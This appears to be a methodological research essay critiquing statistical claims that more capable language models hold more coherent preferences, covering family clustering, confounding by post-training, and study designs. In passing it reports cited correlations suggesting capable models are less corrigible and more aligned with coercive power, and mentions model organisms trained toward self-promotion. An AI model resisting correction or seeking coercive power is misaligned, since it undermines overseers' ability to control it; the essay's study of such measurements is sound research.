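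This check can reveal a dominant family, but it doesn't provide a confidence interval. A cluster bootstrap does, by drawing whole families at random with replacement, refitting the line and repeating this thousands of times. However, it works poorly with as few as seven families. About 34% of the resamples would contain no Qwen models, and about 9% would contain neither Qwen nor Llama models. In that 9%, at most ten of the 33 models in the appendix would determine the slope.

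The wild cluster bootstrap is often better when there are few families. It fits a flat line to the data, then creates artificial datasets by keeping or reversing the signs of all the errors in a family together. Seven families allow $2^7 = 128$ combinations of signs. Reversing every sign gives an equally strong trend in the opposite direction, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/128, or 1.6%. With six families it is 3.1%, and with five it is 6.3%, so a study with five families cannot reach the 5% level with this method, however strong its trend.

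*Wild Bootstrap for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (2021) reports the same limits for a related kind of regression. Its tests can detect effects at the 10% level with at least five informative clusters and at the 5% level with at least six. Developers with only one model on the plot provide little information about the slope, so a study with seven developers may have fewer than seven informative clusters.

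### Accounting for ancestry

Biologists and linguists faced this problem first. Related species inherit traits from common ancestors, so two traits can appear together in dozens of species because they arose together once. In 1985 the biologist Joseph Felsenstein proposed comparing the differences between close relatives, since those differences arose after the relatives split. Researchers can do the same with two models that share a parent, by checking whether the one that gained more capability also gained more coherence.

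Jäger and Wahle (2021), in *Phylogenetic typology*, describe how linguists tried to remedy this problem, first by sampling one language per family, later with mixed-effects models, and more recently with methods based on full family trees. Sampling one model per developer would be simple, but it would leave the study by Mazeika and colleagues with six or seven points, whereas Jäger and Wahle had 1,626 languages from 175 separate lineages.

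Two examples from Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, show how much ancestry can affect a correlation. Across 1,182 languages, those with more speakers tend to have more distinct sounds, with a correlation of 0.39. When Jäger separated differences between language families from differences within them, the correlation was 0.58 between families and −0.07 within them. He concludes that a third factor, probably connected to geography, explains the pattern. By contrast, the link between using prefixes and using prepositions also held within families. In a model based on a family tree, the correlation was 0.73 between families and 0.35 within them (interval 0.07 to 0.62).

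A regression can use the whole tree by assuming that the errors of two models are more alike the more closely the models are related. One common assumption is

$$\operatorname{Cov}(e_i, e_j) = s^2 e^{-\lambda t_{ij}}$$

where $t_{ij}$ is the distance between the two models along the branches of the tree, $s^2$ is the variance of the errors, and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the resemblance fades. Near-duplicates then count as little more than one model, while distant relatives count almost fully.

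This would be difficult to apply to language models because developers rarely publish full family trees, and a model trained on another developer's outputs has ancestors in two families. Linguists have a similar problem when neighbouring languages borrow from each other, and Jäger notes that family trees don't account for such contact. Researchers could instead estimate distances from the models' outputs, as Yax and colleagues did. But capable models tend to give similar outputs even when unrelated, so this correction might remove part of a real capability trend along with the effect of ancestry.

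### Weak models at the low end

A few weak models can produce a strong correlation even when the other models show none. Suppose eight models have capabilities of 75, 77, 79 and so on up to 89, and coherence scores of 92, 90, 91, 93, 93, 91, 90 and 92. Their correlation is zero. Adding two weak models with capabilities of 50 and 52 and coherence scores of 70 and 72 raises the correlation across all ten to 0.94.

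The weakest models are often related too. Three of the five lowest on the MMLU list in *Utility Engineering* are Llama models (Llama 3.2 1B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 13B), and the other two are Qwen2.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 2B. If these Llama models have the same problem with the forced-choice format, it could change the slope of the fitted line.

Very large models can influence a correlation in the same way. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.89 between model size and similarity to brain activity across six Qwen2.5 models. Four of them have fewer than 10 billion parameters and the other two have 32 and 72 billion, so the result is sensitive to the two largest, as the researchers note.

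Refitting the line without each model in turn shows how much any single model influences it. In *Feedback That Backfires* (2026), this moved the estimated size at which a fitted trend would cross its threshold from 20 billion to 79 billion parameters. The paper therefore bases its claim about scale on comparisons within model families. On a plot of coherence against capability, it would also help to refit the line without the weakest third of the models and compare slopes rather than correlations, because correlations shrink when the range of capability narrows.

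### Overlapping groups of neighbours

The strongest correlation in *Utility Engineering* is −0.976, for what the study calls utility convergence, the tendency of capable models to have similar utilities. The researchers grouped each model with the four closest to it in MMLU accuracy. Within each group, they calculated the standard deviation of the five models' utilities for each outcome, averaged it over all outcomes, and plotted the result against MMLU accuracy.

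Neighbouring groups typically share four of their five members, so their values will be similar. The method works much like a moving average, which smooths the scatter around a trend. Suppose individual models' scores had a correlation of 0.756 with capability, and their errors were independent. Averaging each model with its four neighbours would cut the error variance to a fifth and raise the correlation to about 0.93, without adding any information.

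Smoothing also strengthens chance correlations. Across 23 independent points with no trend, a chance correlation typically has a size of about 0.21. Taking a five-point moving average of the same kind of noise raises this to about 0.46. For the published figure, the ordinary formula with 23 points gives a confidence interval of −0.94 to −0.99, but 23 models can form only four non-overlapping groups of five. With four independent points, the interval would run from −0.24 to almost −1.

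These calculations are approximate because the study smoothed a standard deviation within each group instead of averaging individual scores. The convergence may well be real, since pairwise comparisons in a separate chart also show greater similarity among capable models. However, noise could explain some of it, because two models with identical underlying utilities will look different if both answer erratically. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that overlapping training data causes the convergence, which would be another reason not to count the most capable models as independent.

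### Fifteen correlations from the same models

Mazeika and colleagues report 15 correlations with MMLU accuracy, 11 of which exceed 0.5 in absolute value. Besides coherence scores, the measures include how often a model's free-form answers match its highest utility (0.873), its corrigibility (−0.640) and its alignment with coercive power (−0.636). If there were no real trends, 15 independent tests at the 5% level would produce fewer than one significant result on average, so 11 strong correlations look like overwhelming evidence.

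But the tests, like the five coherence scores among them, largely share models and utility fits, so erratic answers from the weak models could affect many of them at once. As a rough estimate from the formula for effective votes, 11 scores with an average correlation of 0.7 would provide about as much information as 1.4 independent ones. A new measure on the same models also can't show whether the trend would hold for other models.

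The study includes a comparison in which the expected trend should not appear, which is more informative than another trend in the expected direction. The researchers tested whether models value some states as a means to others, using scenarios such as working hard to get a promotion. The gap between the models' utilities and a consistent means-to-an-end pattern shrank as MMLU accuracy rose ($r = -0.556$). When the researchers made the scenarios unrealistic, so that hard work lowered the chance of promotion, the gap did not shrink ($r = 0.134$).

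If falling noise alone explained the trend, the gap should shrink in both versions. The difference between the two correlations is uncertain, though. Even with 23 independent models, the 95% intervals for the correlations would be −0.79 to −0.19 and −0.29 to 0.52, which overlap slightly. Because both correlations use the same models, a proper test would compare the two gaps model by model.

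## Post-training as a common cause

Post-training turns a text predictor into an assistant, and it can change both the model's capability score and its preference coherence score. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on example answers. Many then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that score well. The model learns to follow instructions, answer in the requested format and keep a consistent persona.

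A developer with a large budget can afford both a larger model and more careful tuning. If size raises benchmark scores and tuning makes choices more consistent, more capable models will have more coherent preferences even if capability has no effect on coherence. Differences in the amount and quality of tuning could explain the trends in Mazeika et al. and Wang et al., but a contrast between tuned and untuned models could not, because both papers plotted tuned chat models.

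### Confounders, mediators and colliders

In a causal diagram, an arrow from one variable to another means that the first affects the second. Adjusting for a third variable means comparing models that have the same value of that variable, usually by adding it to the regression. The result depends on how the third variable is connected to capability and coherence.

| Third variable | Diagram | Result of adjusting |
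|---|---|---|
| Confounder, such as the developer's tuning effort | capability ← effort → coherence | Removes a false trend |
| Mediator, such as skill at following instructions | capability → skill → coherence | Removes part of a real effect |
| Collider, such as popularity with users | capability → popularity ← coherence | Creates a false trend |

Post-training can appear in either of the first two rows. The developer decides how much tuning to do, and a richer developer may do more. But a more capable model may also learn more from the same tuning, in which case capability produces coherence partly through better instruction-following.

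Correlations alone can't show which diagram is right, because both diagrams can produce the same correlations. Suppose that, across many models, instruction-following correlates at 0.8 with capability and 0.76 with coherence, while capability and coherence correlate at 0.68. If all three variables have a standard deviation of 1, a regression of coherence on the other two gives a coefficient of 0.2 for capability and 0.6 for instruction-following. If instruction-following is a mediator, raising capability by one unit raises coherence by 0.2 directly and by 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 through better instruction-following, for a total of 0.68. If instruction-following is a confounder, the same increase raises coherence by only 0.2.

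Adjusting for a collider biases the correlation even when there is no confounding to correct. Suppose capability and coherence are unrelated, and a model's popularity is the sum of capability, coherence and random noise, with all three terms having the same variance. Among equally popular models, capability and coherence then have a correlation of −0.5, because a less capable model needs some other advantage, such as coherence, to be as popular. Testing only popular models can introduce the same kind of bias without any adjustment.

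The right adjustment depends on the question:

- With no adjustment, the trend describes whether the more capable models that developers release are also more coherent. This is useful for forecasting future releases, provided developers go on tuning models in the same way.
- Adjusting for tuning effort addresses whether a more capable model would be more coherent if its developer tuned it no harder. This is the closest to the claim that coherent values emerge with capability.
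- Adjusting for instruction-following addresses whether capability affects coherence by any other route. A slope of zero here wouldn't show that capability has no effect.

### A trend made by two groups

A confounder can produce a sizeable correlation even when the differences it causes are modest. Suppose half of a set of models are lightly tuned and half are heavily tuned. Within each half, capability and coherence are unrelated, and each has a standard deviation of 1. If the heavily tuned models average two units higher on both measures, the correlation across the whole set is 0.5.

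Each group's average is then one unit from the overall average. This adds 1 to the variance on each axis and 1 to the covariance, so the pooled correlation is

$$r = \frac{0+1}{\sqrt{(1+1)(1+1)}} = 0.5$$

With 23 independent models, the 95% confidence interval would be 0.11 to 0.76, and a researcher would report a significant trend. Adding a group variable to the regression would reduce the expected slope to zero.

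A much larger gap between the two groups would be needed to produce the correlation of 0.756 that Mazeika and colleagues report for held-out utility accuracy. The groups would have to be about 3.5 standard deviations apart on both axes, so they would barely overlap. If tuning varied by degree instead, it would have to account for about three quarters of the variance on each axis. The same applies to skill at answering with a letter. Tuning could much more easily explain a smaller part of the trend.

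### Training on the test task

Post-training can be a confounder only if it raises benchmark scores as well as coherence. The best-known evidence on benchmark scores is *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024), which studies the effects of training models on the kind of question a benchmark asks. This practice is legitimate, unlike training on the benchmark's own questions.

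They took 56 base models, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and split them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers had begun to describe mixing instruction data and question-and-answer text into pre-training. The researchers then fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon$$

where $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is training compute, $c_e$ is the point at which accuracy starts to rise above guessing, $r$ is the accuracy of guessing, and $\varepsilon$ is noise. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. It came to about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems.

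Next, they fine-tuned every model on the same task data. For MMLU, they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice benchmarks, and for GSM8K, about 600,000 mathematics examples. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant. They also reproduced the lead by fine-tuning only some of the older models, then removed it by fine-tuning all of them.

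The answer format explains much of the gap on MMLU. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the probabilities models gave to the full text of each answer, instead of asking for a letter, newer models had no significant lead. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no lead in the usual format but a large one after the researchers rewrote the questions as lettered multiple choice. This is direct evidence that MMLU accuracy partly measures skill at answering multiple-choice questions, a skill that forced-choice preference prompts also require.

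The adjustment moved models an average of 4.8 places in the MMLU ranking, and as many as 16. Before the adjustment, the Qwen 1.5 family looked clearly better than Llama 2, and every Pythia model scored at chance. Afterward, all three families improved with compute in much the same way.

Fine-tuning also changed the apparent emergence of ability. Without it, the older models rose above chance on MMLU at about $10^{22}$ operations of training compute. After fine-tuning on 64,000 examples, they did so at about $6 \times 10^{20}$, roughly a seventeenth as much. A straight line fitted to accuracy against the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Replacing accuracy with the continuous Brier score had not removed the jump. In an abstract for ICLR 2025, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues wrote that emergence "largely vanish[es]" after adjustment, but the full paper describes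 a gradual change that depends on the amount of training.

Later work also separates what a model knows from the formats in which it can answer. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) followed the same facts through pre-training. Competence at completing sentences appeared after 70,000 steps, at multiple-choice questions after 99,000, and at a negated form of multiple choice only after 868,000. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) reviews evidence that the benefit of further tuning depends on a model's starting point. In one study it covers, models with higher accuracy after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up weaker after identical reinforcement learning. Giving every model the same tuning therefore doesn't guarantee equal gains.

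A seven-point lead is about a sixth of the range of MMLU scores on the coherence plots in *Utility Engineering*. Differences of that size could move individual models along the capability axis and change the slope of the fitted line, but they are too small to explain the full spread of scores. Neither Mazeika and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their models on the same task data before measuring the trend, so the effect on their slopes is unknown.

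### The same base model with different tuning

Comparing differently tuned versions of one base model shows whether post-training affects coherence, because they share the same pre-training. The answer depended on the test in Song and colleagues' gamble study, where instruction-tuned models passed weak stochastic transitivity more often than base models but did worse on the mixture test.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, provide figures for decisiveness. They were developing a way to implant beliefs in models and measured preferences to check for damage. They fitted Thurstonian utilities to each model's choices among 500 items and calculated

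$$D = 100 \times \text{average of } |2P(x \text{ beats } y) - 1|$$

from the fitted win probabilities. A model that is evenly split on every pair scores 0, and one that is certain about every pair scores 100.

| Base model | Post-training | Decisiveness | Average win probability of the favoured item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 200,000 instruction examples | 17.6 | 59% |
| Qwen3 14B | Official release | 65.3 | 83% |
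| OLMo 3 32B | Official "Instruct" version | 61.3 | 81% |
| OLMo 3 32B | Official "Think" version | 33.2 | 67% |

The lightly tuned Qwen model, which the researchers had also briefly trained on educational web pages, scored 74.9% on MMLU. That would put it in the upper half of the capability axis used by Mazeika and colleagues, yet it had almost no firm preferences. A good MMLU score is evidently not enough to guarantee firm preferences. However, comparing this model with the official release doesn't separate the effect of tuning from that of capability, because the lightly tuned model scored only 45% on IFEval, a test of following instructions that software can check, while the official release scored 82% with reasoning turned on.

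The OLMo comparison looks more striking. The Think version scored higher than Instruct on a harder version of MMLU (70.2% and 66.3%) and on IFEval (94.6% and 90.5%), though lower on GPQA Diamond, yet it was only about half as decisive. But Nutter and colleagues found odd results for Think on a test of its beliefs, and suspect that the way its chat format handles reasoning caused them. The same problem could have lowered its measured decisiveness, so the 28-point gap is weak evidence on its own.

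Their experiments on further training are more convincing because they compare each model before and after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned released models on invented documents about an AI with an unusual habit, such as promoting itself. Llama 3.3 70B's decisiveness fell from 84.8 to 41.6, while its average score on a set of capability tests fell only from 78.6 to 72.7. Qwen3 14B's decisiveness fell from 65.3 to 33.4, and its capability average fell from 80.7 to 75.1.

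The loss of decisiveness depended heavily on when this training took place. For OLMo Instruct, the researchers trained checkpoints from different stages on the same documents and added the resulting change in weights to the final model. Decisiveness was 63.4 when the checkpoint came from before instruction tuning, slightly above the original 61.3, but between 31.9 and 44.2 when it came from later stages. The documents alone therefore can't explain the loss. Nutter and colleagues suspect that late training interferes with the post-training that made the model coherent. In Llama and Qwen, the change from early training did reduce decisiveness, but by much less than late training did.

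In the research note *your model organisms might be fried* (2026), Arcadia Alignment found a similar pattern in model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately give a flaw in order to study it. Nearly all of those tested were much less decisive than the models they came from, although most kept their MMLU scores. On a plot of coherence against MMLU, a model that kept its score would drop almost straight down. The note also suggests that developers' own later post-training stages might weaken the preferences that instruction tuning leaves in place.

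Developers can also use post-training to give a model a particular utility function. Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an open model towards chosen levels of risk aversion, and its portfolio choices closely matched the targets. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) compared OLMo 3 7B after each stage and found that its tendency to agree with users more than doubled after preference tuning and stayed high after reinforcement learning. That tendency isn't coherence, but the result shows how much a single stage can change a model's behaviour.

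There is evidence that post-training could confound the correlation, since training on the test task raises benchmark scores and changes in tuning can greatly alter decisiveness. The size of these effects among the models in the main trend studies is still unknown. Arcadia Alignment found that decisiveness rises with capability among ordinary models of the same family, which probably have fairly similar tuning. This is evidence against tuning being the whole explanation, unless developers tune their larger models more carefully.

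Similar post-training may also be one reason the seven tuned models in Zhou and Ackerman's study were so close on held-out utility accuracy, along with the ceiling on that score.

### Why base models are hard to compare

Wang and colleagues list the lack of base models as a limitation, because without them they can't test which preferences come from pre-training. But base models are hard to use as a control because they have never learned to treat a question as a request. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, shows a base model continuing an instruction as if it were unfinished text. Asked to choose between a horse and a kayak, such a model might write a third option or the next question in a quiz. These replies would look like incoherent preferences or refusals.

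This problem shaped the design of *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which compared five tuning sequences: supervised fine-tuning alone, and supervised fine-tuning followed by preference tuning, by reinforcement learning, or by both in either order. Every sequence had to begin with supervised fine-tuning because it taught the models to answer with an option number, as the evaluation required. The design can separate the effects of the later stages on a model's values, but it has no untuned model for comparison.

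Researchers can avoid unreadable replies by rescaling the probabilities that a base model gives to "A" and "B", but the model may rarely give either answer. Buchanan and Foster therefore calculate a completeness index, the total probability of the allowed answers before rescaling. If the index is low, the rescaled preference reveals little about what the model would usually do.

Measuring preferences from probabilities in base models and from sampled answers in tuned ones can also make the two look different. If a model has a consistent ranking but follows it only 51% of the time, its probabilities produce no cycles, while the majority of 20 sampled answers produces them almost 25% of the time. Mixing the two methods could therefore make post-training falsely appear to have a large effect, or hide one that exists.

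The very low strict monotonicity of GLM-4.5 Base in the study by Ajayi and colleagues is a possible example. Comparison with the tuned GLM-4.5 Hybrid suggests an enormous benefit from tuning, but much of the gap may arise because the researchers scored the base model from its probabilities.

Suitable checkpoints are scarce too. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) lists OLMo, Instella and Llama 3.1 as rare open models with versions from several stages of post-training. Models labeled "base" are also no longer necessarily untuned, since some developers include instruction data in pre-training.

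### Release date and reasoning mode

Newer models tend to be more capable, but they also tend to have better post-training. That could be why, in the study by Wang and colleagues, release date predicted cycles on the Quora questions about as well as the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index did.

The published rank correlations allow a rough adjustment. Cycle probability correlates at −0.65 with the index and −0.57 with release date, and the index and release date correlate with each other at between 0.75 and 0.97. After adjusting for date, the partial correlation between cycle probability and the index would therefore be between −0.38 and −0.49. After adjusting for the index, the partial correlation between cycle probability and date would be between −0.16 and 0.33. This mildly favours capability over date, but with 20 models, the 95% interval around a partial correlation of −0.4 runs from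 about −0.72 to 0.07.

Adjusting for release date also changes the question to whether the more capable of two models released at about the same time is more coherent. This removes the effect of tuning improvements that every developer adopted at once. It also discards most of the variation in capability, because much of that variation came from progress over time.

Reasoning mode is another possible confounder. Letting a model reason before it answers usually raises its benchmark scores, and Ajayi and colleagues found that it also raised strict monotonicity in all three sizes of GPT-5.4. In the study by Wang and colleagues, nine of the 20 models answered without reasoning. These nine averaged 26 on the Intelligence Index, compared with 42 for the other eleven, and included the six least capable models.

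These scores give a correlation of 0.55 between reasoning and the index. If reasoning explained the whole link between capability and coherence, the correlation between those two would equal 0.55 multiplied by the correlation between reasoning and coherence. That product can't exceed 0.55 in size, but the observed correlation with Quora cycles was −0.67. A simple split between reasoning and non-reasoning models therefore can't account for the full trend in this sample, though it could account for a good part of it. For example, if reasoning had a correlation of −0.5 with cycles, it would contribute about −0.28 of the −0.67.

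Reasoning models also differ in how much they reason, which a yes-or-no variable misses. Wang and colleagues separated reasoning from non-reasoning models when they analyzed tedium aversion, which rose with capability among both the nine models that always reason ($r = 0.83$) and the nine that don't ($r = 0.58$, $p = 0.10$). In their plots of preference coherence, they instead fit a single line to all 20 models.

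## Designs that separate these effects

Random answers vary when researchers repeat a question, and answers driven by order bias switch to the other option when the order is reversed. A real departure from a single ranking persists however often researchers repeat the question. A study can use these differences to estimate random error and order bias separately, then check whether the remaining inconsistency changes with capability.

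### A joint model in five steps

The first step is an equation for one language model's choice between outcomes $i$ and $j$, with utilities $u_i$ and $u_j$:

$$P_{ij} = \sigma\bigl(\beta\,(u_i-u_j)\bigr)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is decisiveness. Researchers would rescale every model's utilities to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Otherwise, doubling the utilities and halving $\beta$ would give the same predictions.

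The next three steps add an order bias $\gamma$, a random-choice share $\alpha$ and a fixed quirk $c_{ij}$ for each pair:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\alpha}{2} + (1-\alpha)\,\sigma\bigl(\beta\,(u_i-u_j+\tau c_{ij}) \pm \gamma\bigr)$$

The sign before $\gamma$ is positive when outcome $i$ comes first and negative when it comes second. A quirk is a recurring push towards one outcome in this pair only. The quirks follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so $\tau$ measures their size relative to the differences in utility. A model with $\tau = 0$ has a single ranking.

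Suppose the horse's utility is one unit above the kayak's and $\beta = 2$. The table adds one parameter at a time:

| Step | Horse wins when listed first | Horse wins when listed second |
|---|---|---|
| Utilities and decisiveness | 88% | 88% |
| Order bias of 1 | 95% | 73% |
| Random-choice share of 20% | 86% | 68% |
| Quirk of half a unit towards the kayak | 80% | 50% |

The parameter $\tau$ also has a direct link to cycles. If the utilities follow a bell curve too, and researchers could ask every question an unlimited number of times in both orders, the share of triples that form cycles would be

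$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{3}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{1}{2+\tau^2}$$

This figure is 0% at $\tau = 0$, 3% at 0.5 and 9% at 1, and it approaches 25% as $\tau$ grows. Decisiveness, order bias and random choice don't appear in the formula, so a noisy model and a decisive one with equally consistent rankings get the same figure.

The fifth step is a regression across language models, where model $m$ has capability $x_m$ and belongs to family $g$:

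$$\ln \tau_m = a_g + b\,x_m + e_m$$

A negative slope $b$ means more capable models depart less from a single ranking. Parallel regressions for $\beta$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ would show whether they are also more decisive, less biased or less random. If $\beta$ rises steeply with capability while $b$ is close to zero, more capable models express their rankings more reliably but don't have more consistent ones.

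The closest published model is the mixture by Chawla and colleagues. It has item scores and a random-choice share, but uses several orderings in place of the quirks. It has no order-bias term, because the researchers balanced the two orders when they collected the answers, and no regression on capability. Refusals would need their own equation, since a model may refuse close pairs more often than clear ones.

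### Parameters that are hard to tell apart

Each parameter depends on a particular kind of data:

| Parameter | What it absorbs | Data that identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Decisiveness, $\beta$ | Noise that changes between askings | Repeated answers on close pairs |
| Order bias, $\gamma$ | A push towards the first or second option | Both orders of the same pair |
| Random-choice share, $\alpha$ | Answers unrelated to the options | Pairs with an obvious winner |
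| Departure from one ranking, $\tau$ | Inconsistencies that recur | Repeated answers on every pair in a set of outcomes |
| Family effect, $a_g$ | Constant differences between families | Models of different capability in each family |

Low decisiveness and random choice look almost the same when two options have similar utilities. For example, one model might have $\beta = 1$ and never choose at random, while another has $\beta = 2$ and picks at random 43% of the time. When the utilities differ by half a unit, the first model picks the better option 62% of the time and the second 63%. At one unit, the figures are 73% and 72%, and it would take about 8,000 answers to tell the models apart reliably. At four units, they are 98% and 78%, and a few dozen answers are enough. A study that mostly asks about closely matched pairs, as the adaptive procedure in *Utility Engineering* does, will therefore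 have trouble separating the two effects.

The two parameters are also related mathematically. *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on training models with varied human preferences, uses a mixed logit model, in which preference strength varies from one choice to the next. A random-choice share is the special case in which that strength is zero for some answers and constant for the rest.

In simulations, the method of Chawla and colleagues failed when random choice dominated or when many orderings had similar scores. With five orderings, it consistently underestimated the share of random choices. On the real data, the fitting algorithm failed its convergence checks for four of the 28 combinations of language model and task. If weaker models answer at random more often, the method will be least reliable for them.

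Quirks are hard to separate from noise for a similar reason. With 20 answers on an evenly matched pair, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.45. Dividing by $\beta$ converts this to the utility scale, where the error is 0.22 for a model with $\beta = 2$ and 2.2 for one with $\beta = 0.2$. An error of 2.2 is larger than most real quirks would be, so the data provide almost no information about any single pair for that model. Fitting all the equations together carries this uncertainty into the slope, while a two-stage analysis that estimates $\tau$ for each model and then treats the estimates as exact ignores it.

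Researchers could also aim for equal precision instead of an equal number of answers. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes a method that repeats each question until the estimate is precise enough, and pools information across questions within each combination of model and task. Researchers would then collect more answers from indecisive models than from decisive ones.

Existing data can support only part of this analysis. Wang and colleagues have released their code and the models' answers, but a single answer per pair can't separate a recurring quirk from a random error. Their Quora questions also form 20 separate groups with no comparisons between them, so the fitting penalty alone determines how scores in one group relate to scores in another. Both problems can be fixed at modest cost, since the queries for all their experiments cost about $800.

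### How many families a study needs

If each model family supplies one independent point, the number of families needed to detect a correlation $r$ at the 5% level with 80% power is approximately

$$n = 3 + \left(\frac{1.96+0.84}{\tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}}\right)^2$$

| Correlation | Families needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 85 |
| 0.5 | 29 |
| 0.7 | 14 |

Measurement error increases the number of model families needed to detect a correlation. If the coherence and capability scores each have a reliability of 0.8, a true correlation of 0.7 appears as 0.56, and detecting it takes 23 families instead of 14.

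Wang and colleagues tested models from ten providers, and *Utility Engineering* covered seven developers. With ten independent points, a study has a 31% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5, and the chance reaches 80% only when the correlation is about 0.79. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents a statistics package for AI evaluations that reports no results for fewer than 15 observations, so it would report none for a dataset with one average per provider. More than 29 organisations may well train language models, but many start from another developer's weights or train on its outputs, so they would not count as 29 independent families.

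Testing several models per family can partly make up for the shortage, provided the families have similar slopes. For example, in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, Takemoto (2026) tested 75 model configurations on Moral Machine dilemmas and measured how far each one's priorities, such as sparing the young or sparing more people, were from those of human participants. The distance fell by about 21% for each tenfold increase in parameters. He then fitted a mixed-effects model in which both the starting level and the slope could vary between families.

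The 75 configurations formed only five groups, one of them labelled "Other". The estimate of the size slope had 5.9 degrees of freedom, which is roughly the amount of independent information behind it. The slope was still clearly negative, at −0.12 with a standard error of 0.016 (95% interval about −0.16 to −0.08). But the estimated correlation between the families' levels and their slopes was exactly −1.00, a common sign that the data can't support separate estimates of the two. The fit is therefore weak evidence about how much the slope would vary among new families.

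Noise could also affect Takemoto's outcome, which is distance from human priorities rather than coherence. If a model picks at random in a share $\alpha$ of its answers, the measured effect of every moral factor shrinks by that share. A model with exactly human priorities would then appear further from people because some of its answers were random.

Ignoring variation between models makes a trend look more certain than it is. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) tests whether models lose sight of a user's goal when they give advice, and compares four capability tiers with three to seven models each. Its regression accounts for differences between scenarios but not between models within a tier, because the researchers judged that including both tier and model would make the test too conservative. But the test would be conservative because there are so few models, which is a real limit of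 the data. A regression that ignores differences between models can show that these particular groups differ, but a claim about capability in general needs more models, even when the existing ones have given thousands of answers.

Even a large sample can still give an imprecise estimate of the trend within families. When Jäger compared prefixes and prepositions in 422 languages, a model that grouped the languages by family estimated the correlation within families at 0.50, with an interval from −0.67 to 0.98. Each language contributed only one coarse category per trait, so the data held little information about differences between close relatives.

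### Designs that need fewer families

Comparing models with a shared origin avoids many differences between developers. These comparisons are also more precise if every model answers the same questions, because a question's difficulty then affects them all alike.

| Design | What stays the same | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints from one training run | Size, architecture and developer | How coherence develops during that run | Other runs, sizes and recipes |
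| A size ladder with one recipe | Training text and methods | The effect of size under that recipe | Other recipes, and capability gained without added size |
| The same weights with different post-training | Size and pre-training | The effect of those tuning methods on that model | The effect of capability when tuning is equal |

Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved at different points in its training, let researchers study rising capability at a fixed model size. But nearby checkpoints are nearly the same model, and almost everything about a model changes during training. Even two unrelated random walks typically have a correlation of about 0.5 in magnitude, however long they are. It is therefore safer to test whether coherence rises most in the intervals where capability does. Early checkpoints also can't answer forced-choice questions in the usual way, so researchers would have to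 score every checkpoint from its answer probabilities or give each one the same brief tuning.

A size ladder needs several training runs at each size. When Zhao and colleagues trained small models to count, the plot of performance against model size showed a sudden jump with one random seed and an almost straight line with another.

Four sizes with five runs each would give 20 independent runs, enough to detect a correlation of about 0.6 with 80% power. The conclusion would apply to other runs with the same recipe, but another developer's recipe might give a different slope. *Language Models Generalize to Human-like Word Order Preferences* (2026) uses a similar design to study grammar. It regresses the strength of a word-order preference on model size, with separate effects for the training seed and the test item. Size had a very small effect, and the type of phrase explained much more of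 the variation.

Comparing different post-training on the same base weights can't isolate capability, because post-training may change capability too. A stronger design would apply each of several post-training recipes to base models of several sizes. Researchers could then estimate how coherence changes with size under one recipe separately from how it differs between recipes at one size. They could also test whether the same recipe increases coherence more in larger models.

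Reasoning is the easiest setting to vary, since researchers can turn it on or off in many models. It can change how steeply a measure rises or falls with model size, as well as the measure's overall level. In Takemoto's fit, a tenfold increase in size reduced the distance from human priorities by 24% for standard models but only about 14% for those with extended reasoning. A single line fitted to both groups would therefore give the wrong slope for each.

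### Simulating models with perfect rankings

Even without a joint model, researchers can find out how large a trend the errors alone would produce. They would simulate a counterpart of every language model on the plot, give each counterpart one fixed ranking, and let the counterparts differ only in their errors:

1. Estimate each real model's decisiveness, order bias, random-choice share and refusal rate.
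2. Generate answers from a simulated model with those values and $\tau = 0$.
3. Put the answers through the whole procedure, including the selection of pairs, the treatment of ties and refusals, the utility fit and the scoring.
4. Correlate the simulated coherence scores with the real models' capability scores.
5. Repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and compare the real correlation with the simulated ones.

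The expected correlation can be above zero even when every model's ranking is equally consistent. Suppose five models have capability scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. Each has a perfectly consistent ranking and chooses the higher-ranked option with probability 0.55, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, respectively. With a majority vote over 20 answers, their expected held-out accuracies are 67%, 81%, 97%, 99.8% and almost 100%, which have a correlation of 0.92 with capability. In a study of these models, an observed correlation of 0.756 would not be evidence that rankings become more consistent as capability increases.

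A coin-flipping baseline can't reveal this problem, because a coin-flipper's behaviour doesn't depend on any real model's capability. If coin-flippers replaced the 23 models in *Utility Engineering*, the correlation between their scores and capability would average zero across repeated trials and fall between about −0.41 and 0.41 in 95% of them. A trend caused entirely by falling noise could easily produce a correlation outside that range. The right baseline is a set of models with equally good rankings but different amounts of noise in their answers.

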